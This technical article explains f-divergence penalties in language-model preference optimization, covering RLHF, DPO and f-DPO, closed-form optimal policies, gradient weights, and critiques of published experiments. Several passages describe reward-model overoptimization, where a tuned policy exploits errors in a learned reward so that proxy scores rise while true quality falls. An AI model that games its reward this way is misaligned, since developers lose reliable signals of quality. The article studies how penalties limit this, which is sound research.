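# f-Divergence Penalties in Preference Optimization of Language Models

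## The penalty that keeps a tuned model near its reference

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Pretraining on large collections of text sets the initial probabilities, and developers then adjust them to make responses that people like, or that an automatic checker accepts, more likely. Preference optimization is the part of this adjustment that uses comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn text predictors into chat assistants. In most versions, the training objective subtracts a penalty that grows as the tuned model, the *policy* π, moves away from the *reference policy* π_ref, a frozen copy of the model it started as.

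The penalty is almost always the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) still describes a KL distance to a reference model as the most popular choice. KL belongs to a larger family of measures called f-divergences, and since 2023 some researchers have replaced it with other f-divergences, usually to get more diverse answers. Models tuned under reverse KL tend to give a narrower range of answers, and Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) suspected in *Beyond Reverse KL* that the divergence was part of the cause.

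### Rewards learned from comparisons

RLHF first turns the comparisons into a score. A reward model r(x, y) takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests, links the numbers to choices:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A response whose reward is 1 higher than another's has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one whose reward is 3 higher has a 95% chance. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the judge chose and y_l is the one the judge rejected. This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt doesn't change it.

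The second stage tunes the language model to maximize

(average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π) − β · D(π, π_ref).

D is the divergence and β the penalty strength. A larger β holds the model closer to the reference.

The penalty is needed mostly because the reward model is wrong in places, and a strong optimizer finds those places. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large "gold" reward model standing in for people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, and then optimized language models against the proxies. The gold score rose and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of KL(π‖π_ref) and the constants a and b depend on the proxy.

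In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tie how far a model can safely move from the reference to the amount of preference data. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, so raising K much above log M adds no further gain. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the data-limited gain by only about 29% in the idealized law. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root-of-log curve fits well (R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with noiseless labels), though a plain logarithm fits almost as well.

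The measured evidence that an explicit KL penalty reduces reward exploitation is weaker than the penalty's popularity suggests. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings, and Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimization at a given distance.

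A second reason for the penalty would hold even with a perfect reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response. If several responses tie, any split among them is equally good. Such ties are normal in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always prints the same correct proof scores as well as one that varies among fifty correct proofs. Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a small KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of the reference policy restricted to its correct answers, with their relative probabilities intact. Even so, some recent work on long chains of reasoning drops the penalty as too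 conservative.

### The reverse KL solution and DPO

With reverse KL as the penalty, the best policy has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponential tilts the reference toward high reward. At β = 0.1, a response with a reward 0.5 above another's gains a factor of e⁵, about 148, in relative probability. To see why this is the optimum, write out KL(π‖π*), insert the formula for π*, and rearrange:

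(average reward) − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*).

The term with Z does not depend on π, and the last KL is zero only when π = π*.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, since it sums over every possible text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. Write u(y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for the ratio between the tuned model's probability of a response and the reference policy's. Their method, DPO, then takes three lines:

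1. Solve the optimum for the reward: r(x, y) = β log u(y) + β log Z(x).
2. Subtract, for a chosen and a rejected response: r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log u(y_w) − β log u(y_l). Z has cancelled.
3. Put the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss: −log σ(β log u(y_w) − β log u(y_l)), averaged over the data.

Training now minimizes a classification loss on stored pairs of responses, without a reward model or a sampling loop. The loss depends only on the quotient u(y_w)/u(y_l), so it can decrease even when both responses become less probable. Researchers call the drop in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*.

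DPO-style methods still over-optimize, even though they drop the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward and found that the d(a − b log d) curve also describes these methods.

### The f-divergence family

An f-divergence is the average, under the reference policy, of a function of the ratio:

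D_f(π, π_ref) = average of f(u(y)) over y drawn from π_ref, with f(1) = 0 and f usually convex.

The function f is the *generator*. The average of u under π_ref is always 1, so for convex f Jensen's inequality gives D_f ≥ f(1) = 0. Because this average is 1, adding c(u − 1) to f does not change the divergence, so two papers can give different generators for the same divergence.

| Divergence | Generator f(u) | Slope f′(u) |
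|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref) | u log u | log u + 1 |
| Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π) | −log u | −1/u |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) |
| Alpha-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α)/(α(α − 1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α |
| Total variation | ½∣u − 1∣ | ½ above u = 1, −½ below |

The formulas come from Wang and colleagues. Their Jensen–Shannon generator gives twice the textbook value, which amounts to doubling β. Their alpha-divergence approaches reverse KL as alpha nears 0 and forward KL as alpha nears 1. Other papers reverse this scale.

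The two KL directions are sensitive to different changes. Suppose the reference gives a response a probability of 10% and tuning drives it toward zero. The response's contribution to forward KL, −0.1 log u, grows without limit, while its contribution to reverse KL shrinks to zero. If tuning instead raises a one-in-a-million response to 10%, reverse KL gains about 1.15 from that response, but forward KL barely changes. Reverse KL is also easier to use in reinforcement learning because it is an average over the tuned model's own samples, which training already produces. A programmer can just subtract β log u from each sampled response's reward.

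The order of the arguments often causes confusion. Here the tuned model comes first and the average is under the second distribution, as in the definition above. Swapping the arguments replaces f(u) with u·f(1/u), which turns u log u into −log u and so one KL divergence into the other. Jensen–Shannon and total variation are symmetric. The order can change even within a paper, as when Wang and colleagues define their penalty as D_f(π, π_ref) but write it as D_f(π_ref, π) in one of the baselines they compare against.

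### Fitting one peak to two

The standard argument about KL direction comes from a fitting problem. The target is a mixture of two equal bell curves, centred at −3 and 3, each with standard deviation 1, and the model must fit it with a single bell curve. One candidate covers only the right-hand peak. Another is centred at 0 and is wide enough (standard deviation about 3.2) to cover both.

Reverse KL is about 0.69 for the narrow curve and 0.94 for the wide one, so minimizing it selects a single peak, which is called *mode-seeking* behavior. Forward KL is about 8.3 for the narrow curve and 0.46 for the wide one, so minimizing it covers both peaks. This *mass-covering* behavior also puts the most probability around 0, where the target has almost none. The two divergences behave differently because reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, which gives little weight to regions the model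 never produces, while forward KL averages over the target's outputs.

*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that mode-seeking training often performs better than mass-covering training, and proposes a regularizer that strengthens the mode-seeking behavior.

The example works only because one bell curve cannot match two. If the model had two peaks, both divergences would reach zero at the same place. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that when the model can represent the target, every such divergence is smallest at the target, but otherwise the minima can lie far apart.

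Real models probably cannot represent most targets exactly. Dymetman studies a case small enough to enumerate, in which texts are three tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of three, and valid if the first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token by looking only at the previous one, so it cannot learn the rule in general. As β shrinks, training under the reverse KL penalty pushes validity to nearly 100%, but at 1/β = 100 a single text holds 99.6% of the probability. When the same policy class is fitted by forward KL to the reference policy's valid texts, it keeps its variety, but only 39% of its outputs are valid. A richer model does not guarantee a better result, since gradient ascent still collapsed at small β with a policy class that could represent the target.

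Intuitions about peaks also change when the model's distribution already has several. Lambert describes experiments on forgetting in which supervised fine-tuning, a forward KL method, took probability away from a model's old skills to cover the new task, whereas reinforcement learning, which minimizes reverse KL, could move one peak and leave the rest in place.

### To the reference, or to a target

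Preference optimization uses f-divergences in two ways, and results about one do not automatically carry over to the other. A *divergence to the reference* is a penalty subtracted from the reward, so each choice of f defines a different best policy. A *divergence to a target* measures how far the model is from a distribution the researcher has specified in advance. Changing f in this second case does not change the target. It affects only how training approaches the target and which approximation the model settles on if it does not get there.

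With reverse KL, penalizing divergence from the reference is equivalent to minimizing divergence from the reward-tilted target π*. By the identity above, maximizing reward minus β · KL(π‖π_ref) is the same as minimizing KL(π‖π*). The proof uses the logarithm to split π/π* into a reward term and a reference term, and other generators do not allow this split. For example, suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference and have rewards 1 and 0, with β = ½. A reverse KL penalty gives the better response a probability of 0.88, as does training toward the tilted target by forward KL. Using forward KL as the penalty gives 0.81.

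The two-peaks picture therefore does not carry over directly to penalties. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the regularizer helps determine both the shape of the target and the divergence to it. They find that under a weak penalty and equal verifiable rewards, both KL directions tend to define targets with concentrated probability. If the optimum is narrow, approaching it with a mass-covering divergence will not restore variety.

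### Measures of diversity and calibration

Comparing these methods requires measuring diversity as well as average reward. *Entropy* is the average of −log π(y|x) over the model's own responses, and is higher when probability is more spread out. *Self-BLEU* measures how much each sampled response overlaps in wording with the others, so a lower score means more varied responses. *Distinct-n* is the share of n-word sequences in the samples that are distinct. A model can score well on any of the three by paraphrasing one idea or by rambling.

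When a checker exists, *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, is more informative. Pass@k can fall while pass@1 rises. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@8 is about 94%. If tuning makes it always solve the first problem and never solve the second, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@8 drops to 50%. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call this pattern a central paradox of RLVR.

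*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. It groups predictions by the probability the model assigned to them, then averages the gaps between that probability and the fraction that were right. A model that assigns 90% probability to each of its answers and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.2. In the preference experiments of Wang and colleagues, the model predicts which of two stored responses people chose, so a low ECE there does not show that the confidence expressed in the model's written claims is justified.

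## Closed-form optimal policies and the f-DPO loss

DPO works because the optimal policy under reverse KL has a closed form whose normalizer cancels when two responses are compared. Wang and colleagues showed that the same holds for several other f-divergences. Their method, f-DPO, keeps DPO's loss but replaces log u with f′(u), where u is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's and f′ is the derivative of the divergence's generator.

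### The constrained problem

Take one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The task is to choose probabilities π(y) that maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Two constraints apply: the probabilities must sum to 1, and none may be negative. Lagrange's method turns the constraints into extra terms. A multiplier λ goes with the sum, and each response gets its own multiplier μ(y) ≥ 0 for the rule against negative probabilities. (Wang and colleagues write α(y) for this one, which invites confusion with the alpha-divergence.)

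L = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − λ(Σ π(y) − 1) + Σ μ(y) π(y)

At the optimum, the derivative of L with respect to every π(y) is zero. The derivative of π_ref · f(π/π_ref) is just f′(u), because the π_ref in front cancels the 1/π_ref from the chain rule. That leaves one equation per response:

r(y) − β f′(u(y)) − λ + μ(y) = 0.

If μ(y) is zero, the equation gives the policy directly:

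u(y) = (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β), and π(y) = π_ref(y) · u(y).

In this equation, βf′(u) is the marginal penalty, the rate at which the penalty changes as a response's probability increases. At the optimum, reward minus marginal penalty is the same number, λ, for every response. If two responses had different values, moving a little probability from the lower to the higher would improve the objective.

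Normalization then determines λ. The average of u under the reference policy must be 1, and raising λ lowers every u, so only one value of λ works. For three responses, it can be found quickly by trial and error. For a language model, computing λ is intractable, as computing Z was in DPO.

### When the per-response multipliers vanish

The derivation needs every μ(y) to be zero. λ is the same for all responses, so it cancels when two responses are compared, but μ(y) can vary between them and would remain.

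Complementary slackness, a standard optimality condition, requires μ(y) · π(y) = 0 here, so each response has either zero probability or a zero multiplier. If the optimal policy gives every response positive probability, all the multipliers are therefore zero.

Differences in slope can fail to match reward differences when the best policy gives a response zero probability. Suppose three responses have reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With the chi-squared penalty f(u) = (u − 1)² and β = 0.1, the best policy is (0, 0.375, 0.625). The true reward difference between the second response and the first is 1, but β times the difference in slopes is only 0.25. The missing 0.75 is the multiplier on the first response's nonnegativity constraint, so a loss that uses only the slopes would get this reward difference wrong.

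Wang and colleagues make three assumptions to ensure that the optimal policy gives every response a positive probability: the reference policy does so, f′ is invertible, and f′ is undefined at u = 0. For the four divergences treated here, f′(u) goes to minus infinity as u approaches zero. Moving a little probability to a response that has none therefore reduces the penalty at an unbounded rate, so no reward gap is large enough to justify dropping a response completely. Chi-squared does not meet this condition because its slope at zero is finite (−2), and total variation does not meet it either. Later work replaced these assumptions on f with an exact condition that does not require f to be convex.

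### Where the normalizer goes

The first formula for the optimum in the paper by Wang and colleagues instead divides by a normalizer: π* = π_ref · (f′)⁻¹(r/β)/Z. This is wrong in general but right for reverse KL, where (f′)⁻¹ is an exponential and subtracting λ inside it is the same as dividing by a constant outside it.

The formula fails for forward KL, where (f′)⁻¹(s) = −1/s. At β = 1, it makes each probability proportional to −π_ref/r, which requires dividing by zero when the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Lowering every reward by 3 avoids this and should not change the optimal policy, since the objective only shifts by a constant. But the formula then gives (0.44, 0.33, 0.22), while the true optimum is (0.27, 0.25, 0.48).

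The slip does not affect the method, because Wang and colleagues use λ in their theorem. They use the divisor form only to explain why other divergences seem hard to handle: a Z inside f′ does not cancel when two responses are compared. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, subtract the normalizer inside the inverse, and theirs is the version to use when implementing one of these policies.

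### The four policies

Inverting each slope gives the policies.

| Penalty | Optimal ratio u | Marginal penalty as u grows |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | proportional to exp(r/β) | no limit |
| Forward KL | β/(λ − r) | levels off |
| Alpha-divergence (near reverse KL at α = 0) | (1 − α(r − λ)/β)^(−1/α) | levels off |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1/(2 exp(−(r − λ)/β) − 1) | levels off |

The value of λ differs from row to row. For forward KL, it must exceed the highest reward, or some ratio would be negative or infinite.

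The optimal policies differ in how much probability they give low-reward responses. Under reverse KL, a response's probability falls exponentially with its reward gap to the best response. The same is true under Jensen–Shannon once the gap is large. Under forward KL, the probability falls only in proportion to 1/(λ − r), and λ never exceeds the best reward by more than β. A response whose reward is g below the best therefore keeps at least 1/(1 + g/β) of its reference probability. For β = 0.1 and a gap of 0.5, this lower bound is one sixth. Under alpha-divergences, the probability falls as a power of the gap, with an exponent of 1/α, so α = 0.5 gives an inverse square.

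For high-reward responses, the last column of the table matters more. Under reverse KL, each doubling of a response's ratio raises the marginal penalty by the same amount, so the marginal penalty eventually matches any reward. Under the other three penalties, the marginal penalty is bounded above. If a response's reward is high enough, the penalty alone cannot stop the ratio from growing, and the only limit is that the added probability must come from other responses.

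### Three responses

The table shows these differences for the same three responses, with reference probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The middle columns use rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The last column raises the third reward to 10 and gives the total probability left on the other two responses.

| Penalty | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Left on the first two if the third reward is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
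| Reverse KL, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.06% |
| Alpha, α = 0.5, β = 1 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 3.4% |
| Forward KL, β = 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 9.2% |
| Jensen–Shannon, β = 1 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.006% |
| Jensen–Shannon, β = 2 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.7% |

With moderate rewards, forward KL puts more probability on the best response than reverse KL does, although a "mass-covering" divergence might be expected to spread probability more evenly. Lowering β to about 0.71 for reverse KL raises its probability on the best response to 0.48, matching forward KL, and gives the policy (0.17, 0.35, 0.48). Compared with this policy, forward KL puts more probability on the worst response and less on the middle one.

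With the third reward at 10, forward KL now gives the more spread-out policy, leaving over a hundred times as much probability on the other two responses as reverse KL does. So which of the two spreads probability more depends on how large the reward gaps are compared with β.

The Jensen–Shannon rows carry a warning about β. At β = 1, Jensen–Shannon looks like the most aggressive choice by far, but much of that is a matter of scale. For small changes, every smooth penalty gives roughly

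u ≈ 1 + (r − average reward under the reference)/(β f″(1)).

The curvature f″(1) is 1 for both KL directions and every alpha-divergence, but ½ for the Jensen–Shannon generator used here. At the same β, the Jensen–Shannon penalty is therefore half as strong near the reference policy. Doubling β to compensate puts its policy between those of the two KL penalties. When an experiment compares divergences at the same β, differences in the results partly reflect penalty strength.

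### Rare responses with high rewards

If the marginal penalty has a ceiling, as it does under forward KL, the optimal policy can give high probability to a response that is very rare under the reference policy. Suppose one response has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 2, while every other response has a reward of 0. At β = 1, reverse KL multiplies the rare response's odds by e², or about 7.4, so its probability stays below one in a hundred thousand, while forward KL raises it to about 50%.

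Because λ must exceed 2, the ordinary responses keep at most half of their total reference probability, and the rare response receives the rest. Making the rare response even rarer under the reference policy hardly changes its share. This happens whenever the reward gap is larger than β(f′(∞) − f′(1)), which equals β for forward KL, β/α for alpha-divergences and about 0.69β for Jensen–Shannon. For reverse KL, the threshold is infinite.

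This is welcome if the rare response is a brilliant proof, but it is what the penalty is supposed to prevent if the response is nonsense that the reward model overrates. In practice, training may never encounter a one-in-a-million response, and a loss on stored pairs is computed only on the responses in the data. But as a specification of what the developer wants, the forward KL penalty protects much less against rare errors in the reward than the reverse KL penalty does.

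No fixed penalty in this group prevents concentration when one option has a large enough lead. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a version of this in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, for reasoning models trained on verified answers. They group a model's attempts into "strategies", sets of attempts that training updates tend to reinforce or suppress together. Under a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy once that strategy's lead over the second-best, divided by β, passes some finite threshold.

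The closed forms show how much the threshold varies between divergences. Suppose the best option has a probability of 10% under the reference policy and all the other options have equal rewards. For the best option to reach 99%, its reward must exceed theirs by about 4.4β under Jensen–Shannon, 6.8β under reverse KL and 90β under forward KL. The result still holds for forward KL, but a developer might never set β low enough, or see rewards large enough, to reach the threshold.

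### Right-or-wrong rewards

In each of these policies, u depends on a response only through its reward, so two responses with equal rewards get the same ratio and keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy.

When the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probabilities of all correct answers by one factor and those of all wrong answers by another, whichever divergence is used. Dymetman's observation that the reverse KL penalty keeps correct answers in their reference proportions therefore extends to all four divergences. On a single prompt, any effect of changing the divergence can also be achieved by changing β. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses, lowering forward KL's β from ½ to about 0.28 gives the same policy as reverse KL at β = ½.

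At the exact optimum, the choice of divergence affects how much accuracy rises on hard prompts compared with easy ones. With the same two settings and a harder prompt, which the reference policy answers correctly 1% of the time, the optimal policy is right about 7% of the time under reverse KL and about 73% under forward KL. Forward KL would still reach 51% at β = ½. The choice has no effect at the optimum on the variety among correct answers to a given prompt. If an experiment with right-or-wrong rewards finds that one divergence preserves more of this variety than another, the cause must be how training approaches the optimum or what the model can represent.

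### The f-DPO loss

With the multipliers gone, the equation for the optimum gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β f′(u(y)) + λ.

λ depends on the prompt but not on the response. Subtracting the reward of the rejected response y_l from that of the preferred response y_w removes it:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β f′(u(y_w)) − β f′(u(y_l)).

The right-hand side is the *margin*. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry loss gives f-DPO:

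−log σ(β f′(u(y_w)) − β f′(u(y_l))), averaged over the data.

For reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1, the ones cancel, and the loss is the DPO loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) derives the equation above in fewer steps, without introducing λ. If the optimum gives both responses positive probability, the derivatives of the objective with respect to those two probabilities must be equal, which gives the equation directly.

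In code, f-DPO differs from DPO only in the line that computes the margin. The training data, the frozen reference policy and the two probabilities per response stay the same.

| Penalty | Margin | Most a winner can add by rising above u = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | β log(u_w/u_l) | no limit |
| Jensen–Shannon | β log(u_w(1 + u_l)/(u_l(1 + u_w))) | 0.69β |
| Alpha-divergence | (β/α)(u_l^(−α) − u_w^(−α)) | β/α |
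| Forward KL | β(1/u_l − 1/u_w) | β |

Except for reverse KL, these losses limit the reward for making a preferred response more likely than it was under the reference, so fitting a confident preference requires making the rejected response less likely. Suppose β = 0.1, the preferred response stays at its reference probability, and the model must assign the preference a 95% probability, which takes a margin of about 3. The rejected response must then fall to 1/31 of its reference probability under forward KL, 1/256 at α = 0.5, and e^(−30), or about one ten-trillionth, under DPO.

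Because u compares whole responses, a factor of e^(−30) is less extreme than it looks. In a 300-token response, it means that each token became about 10% less likely on average. Still, the same β requires very different amounts of movement under different divergences. The differences are much larger than the half-strength Jensen–Shannon penalty in the three-response example would suggest.

Even with unlimited data, f-DPO does not reach DPO's policy, because the ratios that produce the true reward differences depend on f′. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) treats this as a drawback and proposes a family of losses that all share DPO's optimum. It is a drawback if the goal is a more reliable way to reach DPO's policy, but not if the goal is a different policy, which requires a method that changes the optimum.

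Shi and colleagues also used the reward formula to combine models tuned for different goals, such as helpfulness and safety, during text generation without further training. The models must share the same reference policy and the same f. A weighted sum of their rewards then corresponds to a weighted sum of their f′(u) values, plus a constant. Under reverse KL, this amounts to multiplying the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. The constant is as hard to compute as λ, so Shi and colleagues drop it and pick the highest-scoring token at each step. They tested the method on f-DPO models trained with reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon and alpha-divergence penalties (α = 0.3 and 0.5). It generally gave a better trade-off between the two goals than averaging the models' parameters.

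### Gradient weights

The optimum says where training should end up. The gradient says what each step does on the way, and here the choice of f has a compact description. Training changes log-probabilities, and the derivative of f′(u) with respect to log π is u f″(u). One gradient step on a pair therefore moves the parameters in the direction

β σ(−margin) × [u_w f″(u_w) ∇log π(y_w) − u_l f″(u_l) ∇log π(y_l)].

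The factor in front of the brackets is the same for both responses and shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. Inside the brackets, each response has its own weight.

| Penalty | Weight u f″(u) | At u = 4 | At u = 1 | At u = ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1/(1 + u) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | u^(−α) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Forward KL | 1/u | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

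DPO pushes the winner up and the loser down with equal weight, whatever their ratios. The other three losses put less weight on a winner as its ratio grows and more weight on a loser as its ratio shrinks. The loser's weight has a maximum of 1 under Jensen–Shannon but grows without limit under alpha and forward KL. For a winner at u = 4 and a loser at u = ¼, forward KL weights the loser 16 times as heavily as the winner, while Jensen–Shannon and α = 0.5 weight it 4 times as heavily.

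These numbers spread much further apart for long responses. If each token of a 200-token response becomes 5% less likely, u falls to about 0.000035. The weight is then about 28,500 under forward KL, 170 at α = 0.5, and still almost exactly 1 under Jensen–Shannon.

Sun, Xia and colleagues (2024) do a similar analysis in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, which applies f-DPO to image generators. They differentiate with respect to u instead of log π, so their winner-to-loser ratios have an extra factor of u_l/u_w, but the order of the divergences is the same. They conclude that forward KL makes the probability of rejected outputs fall the most and reverse KL the least.

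That conclusion leaves out the common factor. Take β = 0.1 again and hold the winner at its reference probability. Under forward KL, the push on the loser first grows, reaching about six times its starting strength when the loser is at 8% of its reference probability. The growing margin then shrinks the common factor so much that, by the time the loser is at 1%, the push has dropped to a hundredth of its starting strength. DPO keeps pushing for much longer, with 77% of its starting strength left at the same point. The near-stop under forward KL fits a penalty that strongly discourages driving any response's probability toward zero.

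The weights also matter under likelihood displacement, when both responses have become less likely. Suppose the winner has fallen to u = 0.01 and the loser only to 0.02, so that the pair is in the wrong order. Forward KL gives the winner a weight of 100 and the loser 50, so the update strongly raises the winner's likelihood. If instead the winner is at 0.02 and the loser at 0.01, the forward KL margin is already 5 and the pair has almost no further effect on training. When both ratios are small, Jensen–Shannon gives weights close to 1 and nearly the same margin as DPO. Training is then close to DPO, so there is little reason to expect Jensen–Shannon to fix displacement.

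The image experiments do not show the ordering that Sun and colleagues derived. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, and scored its images on 400 prompts. Jensen–Shannon scored slightly higher than reverse KL on all four measures of human preference. On ImageReward, a learned model of people's preferences, they scored 0.631 and 0.619 respectively, with a standard deviation of about 0.94 across prompts. The scores also did not change steadily along the alpha scale, with 0.622 for α = 0.4, 0.491 for α = 0.6 and 0.551 for forward KL. Gaps this small give little support for choosing one divergence over another, and Wang and colleagues' tests on language models are a better guide.

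## What f-DPO measured: accuracy, diversity and calibration

Wang and colleagues tested f-DPO on two small open models to measure how much reward it achieves for a given divergence from the reference policy, and how much diversity each divergence penalty preserves.

### Film reviews and the comparison with PPO

The first test used GPT-2-large, a 2019 model, tuned on IMDB film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. It compared f-DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores, at four penalty strengths from 0.01 to 0.3, while f-DPO used β = 0.1. f-DPO still achieved higher reward at a given divergence. Reverse KL gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest. Jensen–Shannon fell between them, and the alpha-divergences fell between Jensen–Shannon and forward KL.

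PPO had a handicap in this comparison. It normally subtracts the penalty from the reward of each sample, and it also trains a *value function*, a network that predicts how much reward a half-written response will go on to earn. The policy learns from the difference between the prediction and the outcome, so the value function has to be accurate. Some divergences make that very hard, because the penalty on a single sample can be enormous. These are the penalties, before multiplying by β, on a token whose probability has changed a hundredfold:

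| Penalty | Formula per sample | Token now 100 times likelier | Token now 100 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon | (1/u) log(1/u) − (1/u + 1) log((1/u + 1)/2) | 0.64 | 64 |
| Forward KL | (1/u) log(1/u) | −0.05 | 461 |

The tuned model seldom samples a token that it has made a hundred times less likely, so the average penalty stays moderate. But when it does, the penalty is huge, and the value function cannot predict these spikes. Wang and colleagues found that this made training unstable under forward KL and Jensen–Shannon.

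They therefore built a second version of PPO that leaves the reward unchanged and adds the divergence to the loss as a separate term that gradient descent reduces directly. This version beat the usual one for forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the alpha-divergences. f-DPO's lead over the second version is more informative than its lead over the usual one, which was partly broken for every divergence except reverse KL.

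### Accuracy against diversity

The main experiment used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) data, in which people chose the better of two chatbot replies. Accuracy is how often the tuned model picked the reply that people had preferred. To measure diversity, Wang and colleagues sampled 25 replies to each test prompt at three temperatures. (Temperature is a setting that flattens the probabilities of the next token when it is above 1 and sharpens them when it is below 1.) At temperature 1 they found:

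| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| Alpha, α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Alpha, α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

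Alpha ranges from 0, which corresponds to reverse KL, to 1, which corresponds to forward KL. Wang and colleagues interpret the table as showing a trade-off in which developers can give up some accuracy for more varied replies, depending on their needs.

The accuracies are less precise than they look. All six are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test on 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If so, reverse KL beat Jensen–Shannon by only one pair, and the odd order of the alpha rows means nothing. The 13-point gap between forward and reverse KL is too large to be sampling error.

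Forward KL's accuracy of 54.30% is close to chance. It corresponds to 139 correct out of 256, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. So the model with the most diverse replies had learned almost nothing that carried over to new pairs. Its diversity may be what the model had before preference training, but the table has no row for the starting model to check this against. The table also leaves out reverse KL at a larger β, which would likewise lower accuracy and increase diversity.

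Part of the reason may be that forward KL makes the loss easy to satisfy. At β = 0.1, a training pair reaches 95% confidence once the rejected reply's probability falls by only about 1% per token over 300 tokens, and the model can probably do that without learning much about what people like. Forward KL also produces very large gradient weights, so a few badly misordered pairs can dominate an update.

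The gradient weights also explain why Jensen–Shannon gives nearly the same results as reverse KL here. Jensen–Shannon's updates nearly match DPO's once both replies have become much less likely, which often happens in preference training.

Temperature had a larger effect on diversity than the divergence did. Switching from reverse KL to forward KL lowered self-BLEU from 0.880 to 0.834, while keeping reverse KL and raising the temperature to 1.4 lowered it to 0.798 and raised distinct-2 to 0.657. But higher temperatures can ruin the text. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows a two-sentence story from a DPO-tuned model at temperature 1.4 that breaks down into fragments of code. A fair test would compare diversity at equal quality, but the HH experiment has no quality score for the sampled replies.

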